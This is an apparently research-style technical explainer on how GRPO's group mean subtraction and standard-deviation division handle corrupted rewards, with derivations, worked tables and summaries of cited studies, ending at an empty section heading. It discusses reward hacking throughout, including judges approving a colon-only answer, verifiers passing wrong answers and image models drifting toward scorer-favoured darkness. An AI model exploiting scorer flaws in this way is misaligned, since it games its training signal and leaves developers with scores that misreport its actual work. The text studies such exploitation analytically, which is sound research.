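# Group-relative advantage normalization and corrupted rewards: what it cancels and what it magnifies

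## How a group of scores becomes a training update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a scorer gives each one a number. GRPO then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which puts most groups on roughly the same scale. Training makes responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. Scorers make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them, so that its scores rise while its work gets worse. This is called reward hacking. *ERPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of GRPO, argues that normalization within the group protects against reward hacking because advantages that sum to zero can only redistribute credit among the group's responses.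 *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking in image generators to the same normalization, because dividing by a very small standard deviation turns trivial score gaps into large updates.

### The policy gradient

A language model with parameters θ assigns a probability π_θ(y | x) to every response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning calls this distribution the policy. If R(y) is the score of a response, training tries to raise the average score J(θ) over the responses the policy produces. A test suite has no derivative, so the trainer cannot simply differentiate the score. The policy does have one, and that is enough:

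$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The vector ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. We therefore sample some responses, score them, and take a small step along each response's direction, weighted by its advantage, R(y) − b. The step makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, point out that the reinforcement learning algorithms for language models all share this loop and differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and keep the update stable.

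The number b, the baseline, can be anything that does not depend on the response itself. It drops out on average, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

With only a few samples, though, the choice of baseline b matters a lot. Suppose eight responses score between 0.6 and 0.8. With b = 0, the update pushes up the probability of all eight, including the worst, just because they were sampled. Those pushes balance out only over very many samples. With b near 0.7, the update immediately pushes down the probability of the weaker responses.

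R(y) comes from either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a neural network, usually trained on pairs of outputs with the better one labeled, that returns a graded score such as 0.70 or 0.71. A verifier returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It may compare a final answer with an answer key or run a program against a set of tests, and sometimes it is a language model acting as a judge. In a group of eight outputs, pass-or-fail scores are either all equal or split between 0 and 1, whereas graded scores can all differ but fall within 0.01 of one another.

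Both kinds of scorer make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. A checker that compares strings, for instance, can reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2".

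### From a value network to a group mean

Before GRPO, the baseline usually came from a second network trained alongside the policy. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training language models on human preferences, this network is the value function. At each token, it predicts the final score from the prompt and the text so far, and the prediction serves as that token's baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which DeepSeek introduced GRPO, lists two drawbacks of this approach. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes extra memory and computation, and the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a value network that is accurate at every token.

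GRPO does without the value network. It samples G responses to the same prompt from the current policy, scores them together, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Here r_i is the score of response i, s is the spread of the group's scores, and ε is a small stabilizing constant. Every token of response i gets the same advantage A_i. In its simplest form, the contribution of prompt x to the update is the average of A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) over the group.

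GRPO's full objective also includes PPO's ratio between a token's new and old probability, clipped so that one batch of samples cannot move the policy too far. It divides by response length and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. At the first update after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1 and there is nothing to clip, so *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) sets clipping and the penalty aside and studies the advantage alone. The same simplification works well for tracing a bad score through the formula.

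DeepSeek first used the method with a learned reward model, whose training labels came from a rule that checked answers. The company trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses per question, and the model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. *DeepSeekMath* also argues that a group-relative advantage suits reward models because they learn from comparisons between outputs on the same question. That argument is about graded scores, but the method became popular after DeepSeek-R1 paired it with verifiers, and Gupta and Joshi report that this pairing now underpins most open reasoning models. According to Bay and Yearick, groups now usually have only 8 or 16 responses, a size chosen by convention rather than calculation.

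Some researchers still use a value network. A group-relative advantage does not distinguish good steps in a response from bad ones, and training has to wait for the slowest response in each group. Venkatraman and colleagues gave a value network information that the policy never saw, such as the correct answer, and it outperformed the group mean in all three settings where they compared the two. They used a single 4-billion-parameter model and two or three random seeds per setting.

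The formula in *DeepSeekMath* has no ε, so a group whose scores are all equal gives zero divided by zero. Implementations either add a small constant to the spread or skip the group, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the group then contributes no gradient. The normalization code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets ε to 10⁻⁶ and computes the standard deviation with divisor G − 1 instead of G. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) adds ε to the variance inside the square root, where a value of 10⁻⁶ would keep the denominator from falling below 0.001. The handling of ε matters little when s is 0.5 but a lot when s is around 0.001.

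Two related formulas appear often in the literature. The leave-one-out baseline scores each response against the average of the other G − 1 responses; *Back to Basics* (2024) credits the idea to Kool and colleagues. Mean-only GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, giving A_i = r_i − r̄. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses this advantage in its method, Dr. GRPO, which also drops the division by response length.

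The leave-one-out baseline settles a doubt about the group mean. A baseline must not depend on the response it applies to, and the group mean plainly does, since it includes that response's score. The damage turns out to be trivial. If b_i is the leave-one-out baseline, then

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

so the two advantages differ only by a constant factor, 7/8 in a group of eight, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up. Subtracting the mean is therefore uncontroversial. The dispute is over the division, which some researchers defend as a stabilizer and others blame for distorting what the model learns.

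### Four ways a score can be wrong

Let c_i be the clean reward, the score that response i would get from an uncorrupted scorer. The number that actually enters the formula is r_i = c_i + e_i, where e_i is the corruption. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, use the same decomposition for language models that judge travel plans. The equation is the same whether e_i comes from a flaw nobody noticed or from an attacker who planted it. Four forms of corruption cover most cases, and one expression holds them all:

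$$r_i = a\,c_i + b + \delta\,d_i + \xi_i$$

The term b (no longer the baseline) is a shared offset, added equally to the reward of every response in the group. For example, a reward model that rates all answers to medical questions 0.2 too high adds a shared offset of 0.2. The factor a changes the scale. With a = 0.5, the gap between a good and a bad response halves, and a negative a would reverse their order. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* analyses the two together, as a map from a test score q to αq + β.

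The third term is the corrupted difference, where d_i is 1 if the response shows some target behaviour and 0 if it does not, and δ is the extra score the behaviour earns. Wang and colleagues found that one image scorer, UnifiedReward, tended to give higher scores to unnaturally dark pictures, while another, HPSv2, encouraged oversaturated ones. Text scorers have similar flaws. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response containing only a colon. With a pass-or-fail score, that makes δ a full point.

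The last term, ξ_i, is random error, which varies from response to response for reasons unrelated to what the response contains. Zheng and colleagues sent each travel plan to a judge five times without changing it, with the judge set to pick its most probable output. The scores from DeepSeek-V4-Flash still varied. Those from Gemini-3-Flash did not, but they changed when the researchers reworded a plan or reordered its parts without changing its content. Zheng and colleagues model both effects as random error. The effect of wording and order is a borderline case, since a policy could learn whichever wording a judge consistently prefers, and the preference would then be a corrupted difference. A single group is not enough to distinguish random error from a corrupted difference, because a chance bonus of 0.01 and a planted one give identical advantages. The two can be distinguished over many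 groups, because the planted bonus goes to the same behaviour every time.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a definition by Skalse and colleagues that helps in judging how much harm each form can do. For each policy, the given reward and the clean reward are averaged separately over the prompts and the policy's responses. The pair of rewards is hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the average given reward while lowering the average clean reward.

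An offset that depends only on the prompt adds the same constant to every policy's average, so no change of policy can exploit it. A single positive scale for all prompts is also harmless, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A scale that varies between prompts can be exploited, because a policy can raise its given reward by gaining a little clean reward where the scorer stretches it and losing more where the scorer shrinks it. Random error with mean zero doesn't change the averages. With a corrupted difference of δ, a policy can raise its given reward by showing the target behaviour more often whenever the behaviour lowers clean reward by less than δ. Whether the reward can be hacked depends on the clean and given rewards, not on the training algorithm, but how hard a particular δ pushes the model depends on GRPO's subtraction and division.

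### Two groups of eight

Two groups of eight responses illustrate the arithmetic. In the spread group, four responses score 1 and four score 0, as a verifier might score answers to a problem that the model solves about half the time. In the tied group, all eight score 0.70, as a reward model might score answers of equal quality.

| | Spread group | Tied group |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scores | four at 1, four at 0 | eight at 0.70 |
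| Mean | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Group spread s | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clean advantages | +1 for the ones, −1 for the zeros | 0 for all |
| Scores with the bonus | four at 1, one at 0.01, three at 0 | one at 0.71, seven at 0.70 |

In the spread group, every score lies 0.5 from the mean, so s is also 0.5 and the advantages are ±0.5/0.5 = ±1. An ε of 10⁻⁶ changes them by only about 0.000002, while using G − 1 instead of G as the divisor in s would give ±0.94. For pass-or-fail scores, Bay and Yearick write s as √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of passes, and this also gives 0.5 for k = 4 and G = 8. The update moves the model toward the four correct responses and away from the four wrong ones.

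In the tied group every numerator is zero, so with any positive ε every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimate that all scores are equal in 44% of groups of eight. In those groups every answer passed or every answer failed, but a tie at 0.70 also makes every advantage zero.

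In this example, the corruption adds 0.01 to the score of one response in each group, perhaps through a minor reward term for formatting. In the spread group, the bonus goes to a response that scored 0 and equals a hundredth of the gap between a right and a wrong answer. In the tied group, it is the only difference among the eight scores.

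## Corruption shared by the whole group cancels

Suppose the scorer adds the 0.01 bonus to all eight responses in a group instead of one. Every response in the tied group then scores 0.71, which is also the group's mean. In the spread group, the scores become 1.01 and 0.01 and the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.51, so each response is still 0.5 above or below the mean. Both groups have the same advantages as without the bonus, and this would be true even if the bonus were 100.

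### What subtracting the mean removes

The proof takes two lines. Let r′_i = r_i + b(x), where b(x) can depend on the prompt in any way but is the same for all responses to it. The group mean becomes r̄ + b(x), so

$$r'_i - \bar r' = \big(r_i + b(x)\big) - \big(\bar r + b(x)\big) = r_i - \bar r$$

The group spread is the root mean square of these same differences, so neither it nor the advantage changes. The rest of GRPO uses the scores only through the advantages, so the update is also unchanged, with or without clipping and the other parts of the full objective.

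Now let the corruption differ between responses. With r_i = c_i + e_i as before, and with c̄ and ē for the group averages of clean reward and corruption,

$$r_i - \bar r = (c_i - \bar c) + (e_i - \bar e)$$

The subtraction removes ē, the average corruption in the group, and passes on whatever deviates from that average. If k of the G responses show the target behaviour and earn a bonus of δ, then ē = δk/G. Each response with the bonus keeps δ(1 − k/G) of it, and each response without the bonus ends up δk/G lower than its clean score would put it. In a group of eight:

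| Responses with the bonus | Removed | Left on each response with it | Left on each response without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125δ | +0.875δ | −0.125δ |
| 4 | 0.5δ | +0.5δ | −0.5δ |
| 7 | 0.875δ | +0.125δ | −0.875δ |
| 8 | δ | 0 | none in group |

The corruption cancels only in the top and bottom rows. In every mixed group, the gap between a response with the bonus and one without it is still δ. When seven of the eight responses get the bonus, subtracting the group mean removes 87.5% of it from each of them, but also penalizes the one response that lacks the target behaviour by 0.875δ.

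Averaging over many groups makes the same point. The group mean is a baseline, and a baseline does not change the direction of the average update. If p is the probability that a response to the prompt shows the target behaviour, the bonus contributes

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

to the average update of mean-only GRPO. With eight responses that is 7/8 of the push the bonus would give with no baseline at all. Subtracting the mean therefore offers essentially no protection against a corrupted difference. A shared offset, on the other hand, would average out even without a baseline. What the subtraction adds is that the offset drops out of every single group as well.

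Cancelling also does not undo a behaviour the model has already learned. Once all eight responses show the behaviour, the bonus no longer makes it more probable. But if the behaviour lowers the clean reward of all eight by 0.3, that loss cancels along with the bonus.

### Why reward models have a different offset for each prompt

Shared offsets are common because developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer the first response:

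$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

A Bradley–Terry reward model that scores two responses 2 and 1 predicts that the first wins 73% of the time, and so does one that scores them 12 and 11. Both fit the preference data equally well, so the training loss leaves one constant per prompt undetermined. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function b(x) of the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions have the same loss under Bradley–Terry and under Plackett–Luce, its extension to rankings of several responses. They conclude that scores should not be compared across prompts, because adding a suitable b(x) reverses any such comparison without changing the loss.

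*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) restates this result and contrasts it with training on ratings. When a model learns to predict human ratings of each response, say from 0 to 4, the squared error includes the gap between the model's average score for a prompt and the average human rating for that prompt. Training therefore moves the offset toward the ratings.

They also measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a public collection of responses with human ratings, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the human ratings of the same responses it was −0.01, which is within estimation error of zero. The reward models' scores therefore had a prompt-level component that the human ratings lacked. The undetermined constant cannot fully explain this component, because three of the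 six models were trained on ratings, and two language models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 0.46 and 0.50. GRPO subtracts the component before it reaches the update, whatever its cause.

Some researchers now design scorers to rely on this cancellation. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent on a judge's scores for attempts cut off after 40 turns. Ideally, each score would equal the probability that the attempt goes on to succeed. The researchers prove that the scores in a group can all be off by the same constant, because subtracting the group's mean removes it, so the judge need not be calibrated across tasks or stages of a task. The agent solved 51.6% of test problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 49.7% for an agent trained on complete attempts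 and test results, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. But the judge also made large errors that were not shared by the whole group. When one attempt got further on the tests than another, the judge ranked the two in the same order only about 60–65% of the time.

### What a value network has to learn first

PPO does not have this exact invariance. Its advantage for a token is a weighted sum of one-step prediction errors,

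$$u_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = u_t + (\lambda\gamma)\,u_{t+1} + (\lambda\gamma)^2\,u_{t+2} + \dots$$

where V(s_t) is the value network's prediction from the text so far, and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1. A reward model scores only the finished response, so r_t is zero except at the end. Wu and colleagues add b(x) to that final score and leave the value network as it was. Only the last prediction error changes, and it enters each earlier token's advantage with a weight that shrinks with distance. They write the change for token t of T as

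$$(\lambda\gamma)^{T-t+1}\, b(x)$$

With λγ = 0.95, an exponent of 10 leaves 60% of the offset and an exponent of 100 leaves 0.6%, so the offset acts mostly on the last few dozen tokens. Since b(x) can be any number, it can give those tokens any advantage, including one with the wrong sign. Wu and colleagues conclude that two equivalent reward functions can produce different policy updates. Their proof assumes that both runs start with the same value network and that the policy and value networks have separate parameters.

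The value network can cancel the offset only after learning it. For a one-token response, the advantage is r − V(x), so V(x) must rise by exactly b(x). For longer responses with γ = 1, the prediction must rise by b(x) at every token. The prediction errors before the last token then stay the same because both V terms rise equally, and at the last token the higher prediction cancels the higher score. Any part of the offset that the network hasn't learned stays in the advantages. If the offset is 5 and the network has learned 80% of it, an offset of 1 remains.

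How quickly a network learns the offset depends on how predictable the offset is. A network could quickly learn that medical questions score 0.2 too high and apply this to medical questions it has never seen. If the offset varies from prompt to prompt without a pattern, the network cannot predict it for a new prompt. GRPO does not need to predict the offset, because all responses in a group share it.

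There is some indirect evidence that invariance helps in practice. Wu and colleagues propose P3O, which samples two responses per prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. Up to a constant factor, this difference is the advantage in mean-only GRPO with G = 2. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. However, P3O also drops the value network and updates on whole responses instead of individual tokens, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from cancelling offsets.

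### Corruption that only looks shared

The proof requires the same amount to be added to every response's final score. Applying the same scoring rule to every response can still add different amounts.

A bonus of 0.02 per reasoning step has the same rate for every response, but its total depends on length. Four responses with 5, 10, 10 and 15 steps receive 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. Subtracting the mean of 0.20 leaves −0.10, 0, 0 and +0.10, or in general 0.02(n_i − n̄) for a response with n_i steps in a group that averages n̄. The corruption therefore still favours long responses, and a constant penalty per step would favour short ones. The bonus cancels completely only if all responses have the same number of steps.

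A limit on the scale can also turn an equal addition into an unequal one. Suppose the clean rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the scorer adds 0.5 to each but cannot give more than 1:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clean reward minus mean | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Score after adding 0.5, capped at 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
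| Addition that survives the cap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score minus mean | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The cap lowers the reward of response 3 by 0.1 and that of response 4 by 0.3. As a result, training no longer makes response 2 less probable, even though it is worse than average, and response 4 gets no more credit than response 3. Without the cap, each response's difference from the mean would have matched its clean value. A negative offset causes the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

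With an offset of 0.8 or more, all four responses would score 1. A verifier that passes everything gives the same result, but its corruption differs between right and wrong answers, so it is not a shared offset even though all its scores are equal. In the spread group, the four correct responses correctly score 1, while the four wrong ones score 1 when they should score 0. Subtracting the average corruption of 0.5 leaves −0.5 on the correct responses and +0.5 on the wrong ones. These cancel the clean differences of +0.5 and −0.5, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that prompt, even though its average score is perfect.

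Training code can detect an uninformative group but can't repair it. Yao and colleagues discard a group and sample a new one if the judge rates the attempts as indistinguishable or if the scores span too small a range. Resampling works when the model happened to produce eight similar attempts, but if the scorer passes everything, the next group will be just as uninformative.

### True information that the subtraction removes

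Subtracting the group mean removes clean reward as well as corruption. Wu and colleagues treat the prompt-level part of a score as noise because preference data don't determine it, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that it can be informative. They used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts in HelpSteer, a dataset in which average human ratings differ between prompts. Selecting by the models' raw scores gave an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for random selection. They then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from twelve separately generated responses. This kept the order of responses within each prompt but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 for all six models.

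This matters when filtering data across many prompts, but it is less of a problem for GRPO, because training changes the model's responses, not its prompts. However, GRPO does lose all information about whether a whole group is good or bad.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, see this as a fundamental flaw. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions to coding or mathematics problems. The reward was 1 or 0.5 when the model rated the correct solution higher, and −1 or −2 when it did not. In one example, the model preferred the wrong solution and received −1. The group mean was −1.125, as it would be if seven responses scored −1 and one scored −2. The failed response therefore received an advantage of +0.125, and training made it more probable. In a representative batch early in training, 18% of all responses were failures with a positive advantage.

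Their method, CoRPO, replaces the group mean with a minimum standard whenever the mean falls below it:

$$b_{\text{CoRPO}} = \max(R_{\min},\ \bar r)$$

R_min is the lowest reward that counts as correct, here 0. The failed response in the example then gets −1 − 0 = −1. The results are mixed. Each row below gives the average accuracy, in percent, over 16 samples per problem:

| Training domain | Test domain | GRPO | CoRPO |
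|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

Garg and colleagues emphasize that CoRPO transfers better to the other domain. The gain is 1.5 points from coding to mathematics but only 0.2 from mathematics to coding, and in both cases CoRPO loses about 1.5 points in the domain it trained on.

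The policy gradient also gives a reason to doubt that the positive advantage is a mistake. In a group with seven scores of −1 and one of −2, the update moves probability away from the worst response, which raises the average reward. If a correct response later appears in a group, it will have by far the largest advantage. CoRPO instead lowers the probability of all eight failures and shifts that probability to unsampled responses. This could help exploration, as Garg and colleagues argue, but it comes from a deliberate bias in the baseline.

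A fixed standard also loses the invariance to a shared offset. Adding an offset of 1.5 to the example changes the scores to 0.5 for seven responses and −0.5 for one. The mean is now 0.375, above the standard, so CoRPO again gives the seven failures an advantage of +0.125. With an offset of −1.5, a group of eight fully correct responses would score −0.5 each, and CoRPO would push all of them down. The experiments had no such offset because a fixed rule calculated the reward from known labels. CoRPO would be riskier with a learned reward model, because the standard is meaningful only if the scores are correct in absolute terms.

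Subtracting the mean can also remove a reward that the designer added on purpose. This happens when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as with a bonus for diversity. Take two responses with quality scores f₁ and f₂, and let both receive a bonus of w·d, where d is the distance between them:

$$A_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{2} = \frac{(f_1 + w d) - (f_2 + w d)}{2} = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2}$$

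The distance d is the same in both directions, so the bonus cancels however large w is. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens in larger groups. A response that differs from the others raises its own bonus and, by the same total amount, the bonuses of the other responses. An update that aims at the group's total reward should count both effects, which gives the bonus a weight of 2. GRPO counts the response's own bonus with weight 1, but the other responses' bonuses are part of the mean that it subtracts, so they enter with weight −1/(G − 1). The fraction of the intended weight that survives is

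$$\frac{1 - \frac{1}{G-1}}{2} = \frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

This is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and stays below one half for any group size. If every response in the group receives the same reward, for instance one point each when at least one response is correct, GRPO cancels all of it.

Gao and colleagues tested this with mean-only GRPO on a 9-billion-parameter model. They rewarded the model for matching the distribution of answers that people in a given country gave to survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA. With groups of two responses, training raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model nearly always gave the most popular answer. With groups of four or eight, the error was 0.18, barely lower than before training. A second experiment rewarded both quality and diversity on open-ended prompts. With groups of two, the number of distinct answers in ten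 samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65, while the quality of individual answers rose.

The proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits a response with the difference it makes to the reward of the whole group. If R(𝒢) is the total reward of the group and R(𝒢∖k) the total recalculated without response k, then

$$A_k = R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal{G}\setminus k)$$

It lowered the survey error to between 0.07 and 0.08 at all three group sizes and kept 4.56 distinct answers in the second experiment.

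Gao and colleagues argue that a response changes the other responses' rewards, and therefore the mean that GRPO subtracts from its own reward. They are answering the paper that introduced GAPO, a method that rewards rare answers. By their account, that paper defends the ordinary GRPO update as unbiased because the reward formula does not contain the model's parameters. A larger bonus can make up for the loss when the bonus is simple and symmetric, if the designer multiplies it by 3 with four responses or by 7/3 with eight. No multiplier works with two responses, and none fully works at any group size when the bonus is quality times distance.

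Team-GRPO still cancels an ordinary shared offset in groups of three or more, since b(x) adds G·b(x) to both terms. Unlike GRPO, it does not weaken symmetric terms, including corrupted ones. If the distance measure wrongly treats paraphrases as different answers, GRPO with two responses cancels the error along with the bonus, whereas Team-GRPO trains the model on it at full weight.

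## What dividing by the group's spread does

After subtracting the mean, GRPO divides by the group spread s. The gap between two responses becomes (r_i − r_j)/s, so the division multiplies every gap in the group by the same gain, 1/s. Gaps grow when s is below 1 and shrink when it is above 1. In the spread group s is 0.5, and the gap of 1 between a right and a wrong answer becomes 2. If s is only 0.01, the gain is 100. If the scores run from 0 to 100 and s is 20, the gain is 0.05.

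### Four properties

These hold for any group whose scores are not all equal, with ε set to zero for now.

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant a changes nothing, because the differences from the mean and the spread both grow by the same factor:

$$\frac{a r_i - a\bar r}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Since a shared offset also drops out, GRPO's advantages stay the same when a scorer turns each clean reward c into ac + b, even if a and b differ from prompt to prompt. Mean-only GRPO cancels b but not a. If a reward model's scores for medical questions span half the usual range, mean-only GRPO takes half-size steps on those questions. However, dividing by the spread also removes real differences in scale. Eight responses whose true rewards differ by hundredths of a point get the same advantages as eight whose rewards differ in the same pattern by whole points.

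The division also gives every group the same total size. The squared differences from the mean add up to Gs², by the definition of s, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{G s^2}{s^2} = G$$

A group with a spread of 0.001 and a group with a spread of 0.5 both end up with a root-mean-square advantage of 1.

No single advantage can exceed √(G−1). The advantages sum to zero, so the other G − 1 must add up to −A_i, and their squares are smallest when they are all equal. Their squares therefore add up to at least A_i²/(G−1), which gives

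$$G \;\ge\; A_i^2 + \frac{A_i^2}{G-1} = A_i^2\,\frac{G}{G-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad |A_i| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

A response reaches the bound when all the other scores are equal. With the sample standard deviation (divisor G − 1), the spread is larger by a factor of √(G/(G−1)), and the bound falls to (G−1)/√G. For eight responses, the bound is 2.65 with the population standard deviation and 2.47 with the sample standard deviation.

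Dividing by s doesn't change the sign of any response's advantage, because s is positive. Within one group, GRPO's update is therefore mean-only GRPO's update multiplied by 1/s, and it points in the same direction. If corruption has lifted a bad response above the group mean, the division doesn't cause or correct that mistake.

Over many groups, dividing by s can change the direction of the average update, because s varies from group to group. This is clearest in a group of two, where s = |r₁ − r₂|/2. The advantages are then always +1 and −1, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, they depend only on the sign of r₁ − r₂. Suppose one kind of response always scores 0.6, and another scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. When a group contains one of each, mean-only GRPO on average favours the second kind, which has the higher mean. Division makes the update favour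 the first kind instead, because it wins more often: it scores higher in 60% of these groups, which gives it an average advantage of +0.2.

For larger groups, Gao and colleagues found no closed formula for this distortion and computed it numerically. In their diversity example, training settles at a balance between two answers, and division shifted that balance by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the prediction for groups of four and eight.

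### Pass-or-fail scores limit the gain

With pass-or-fail scores, s depends only on the number of passes k, since s = √(k(G−k))/G. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, write out the resulting advantages:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

For a group of eight:

| Passes k | Spread s | Gain 1/s | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
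|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 3.02 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 2.31 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.484 | 2.07 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 2.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 2.07 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 6 | 0.433 | 2.31 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.331 | 3.02 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In a group with both outcomes, the spread s is smallest when a single response differs from the rest. It is then √(G−1)/G, so the gain ranges from 2, at an even split, to G/√(G−1), which is 3.0 for eight responses and 8.1 for 64. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) also notes that the spread is at least 0.24 in such groups of up to 16 responses. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with eight responses, dividing by s stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant.

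This limits how much the division can magnify a verifier's mistake. If the verifier accepts one of eight wrong answers, that answer gets the maximum advantage of 2.65. But most of the harm comes from the mistake itself, which adds a full point of reward. The division magnifies that point by a factor of at most 1.51 relative to an evenly split group.

Graded scores have no such limit. If one of eight responses scores δ more than the other seven, which are tied, s is 0.331δ and the gain is 3.02/δ. Li and colleagues met this problem while training models to recommend films to Reddit users. The model writes several ranked lists for each request, and they considered scoring each title by the share of people answering the request who had named it. Suppose that, at some position, one of eight lists has a title that one person out of 40 named, and the other seven lists have no match. The scores are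 0.025 and seven zeros. After division, the title gets practically the same advantage as one that all 40 people had named.

In one run, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this averaged score diverged. Its KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without trouble on the same kind of score, with an added control on list length, and did as well as with pass-or-fail scores (a difference of −0.08 points, with a confidence interval from −0.45 to +0.29). Since the model and the length control both changed, it is hard to say which one kept training stable. Li and colleagues call the 40-fold effect a worst case, but they chose a pass-or-fail score because its gain is bounded.

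### The stabilizing constant

The only thing that caps the gain for graded scores is ε. With it, the gain is 1/(s + ε), and each advantage is s/(s + ε) of its full size. The table shows a group of eight with a spread of 0.0003, where one response scores about 0.0009 more than seven tied ones:

| ε | Gain | Share of full size | Advantage of the top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,333 | 100% | 2.65 |
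| 10⁻⁶ | 3,322 | 99.7% | 2.64 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2,500 | 75% | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.008 |

An ε of 10⁻⁶ prevents division by zero and barely changes the advantages in a group with a spread of 0.0003. At 10⁻⁴, the value Li and colleagues used, ε reduces those advantages by a quarter. The reduction is always half when s = ε, so ε works as a soft threshold. GRPO divides groups with a much larger spread almost as usual and treats groups with a much smaller spread almost as mean-only GRPO would, with a fixed gain of 1/ε. If 10⁻⁶ is added under the square root instead, the denominator for the same group is 0.00104, which leaves 29% of the full advantage.

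An ε as large as 0.1 also shrinks the advantages in the spread group from 1 to 0.83, and those in a group with one pass in eight by 23%. Because ε has the same units as the scores, the advantages now depend on the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies all scores by 100 and leaves ε at 0.1, the spread in the example becomes 0.03 and the advantages rise from 0.3% to 23% of their full size.

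### One extreme score

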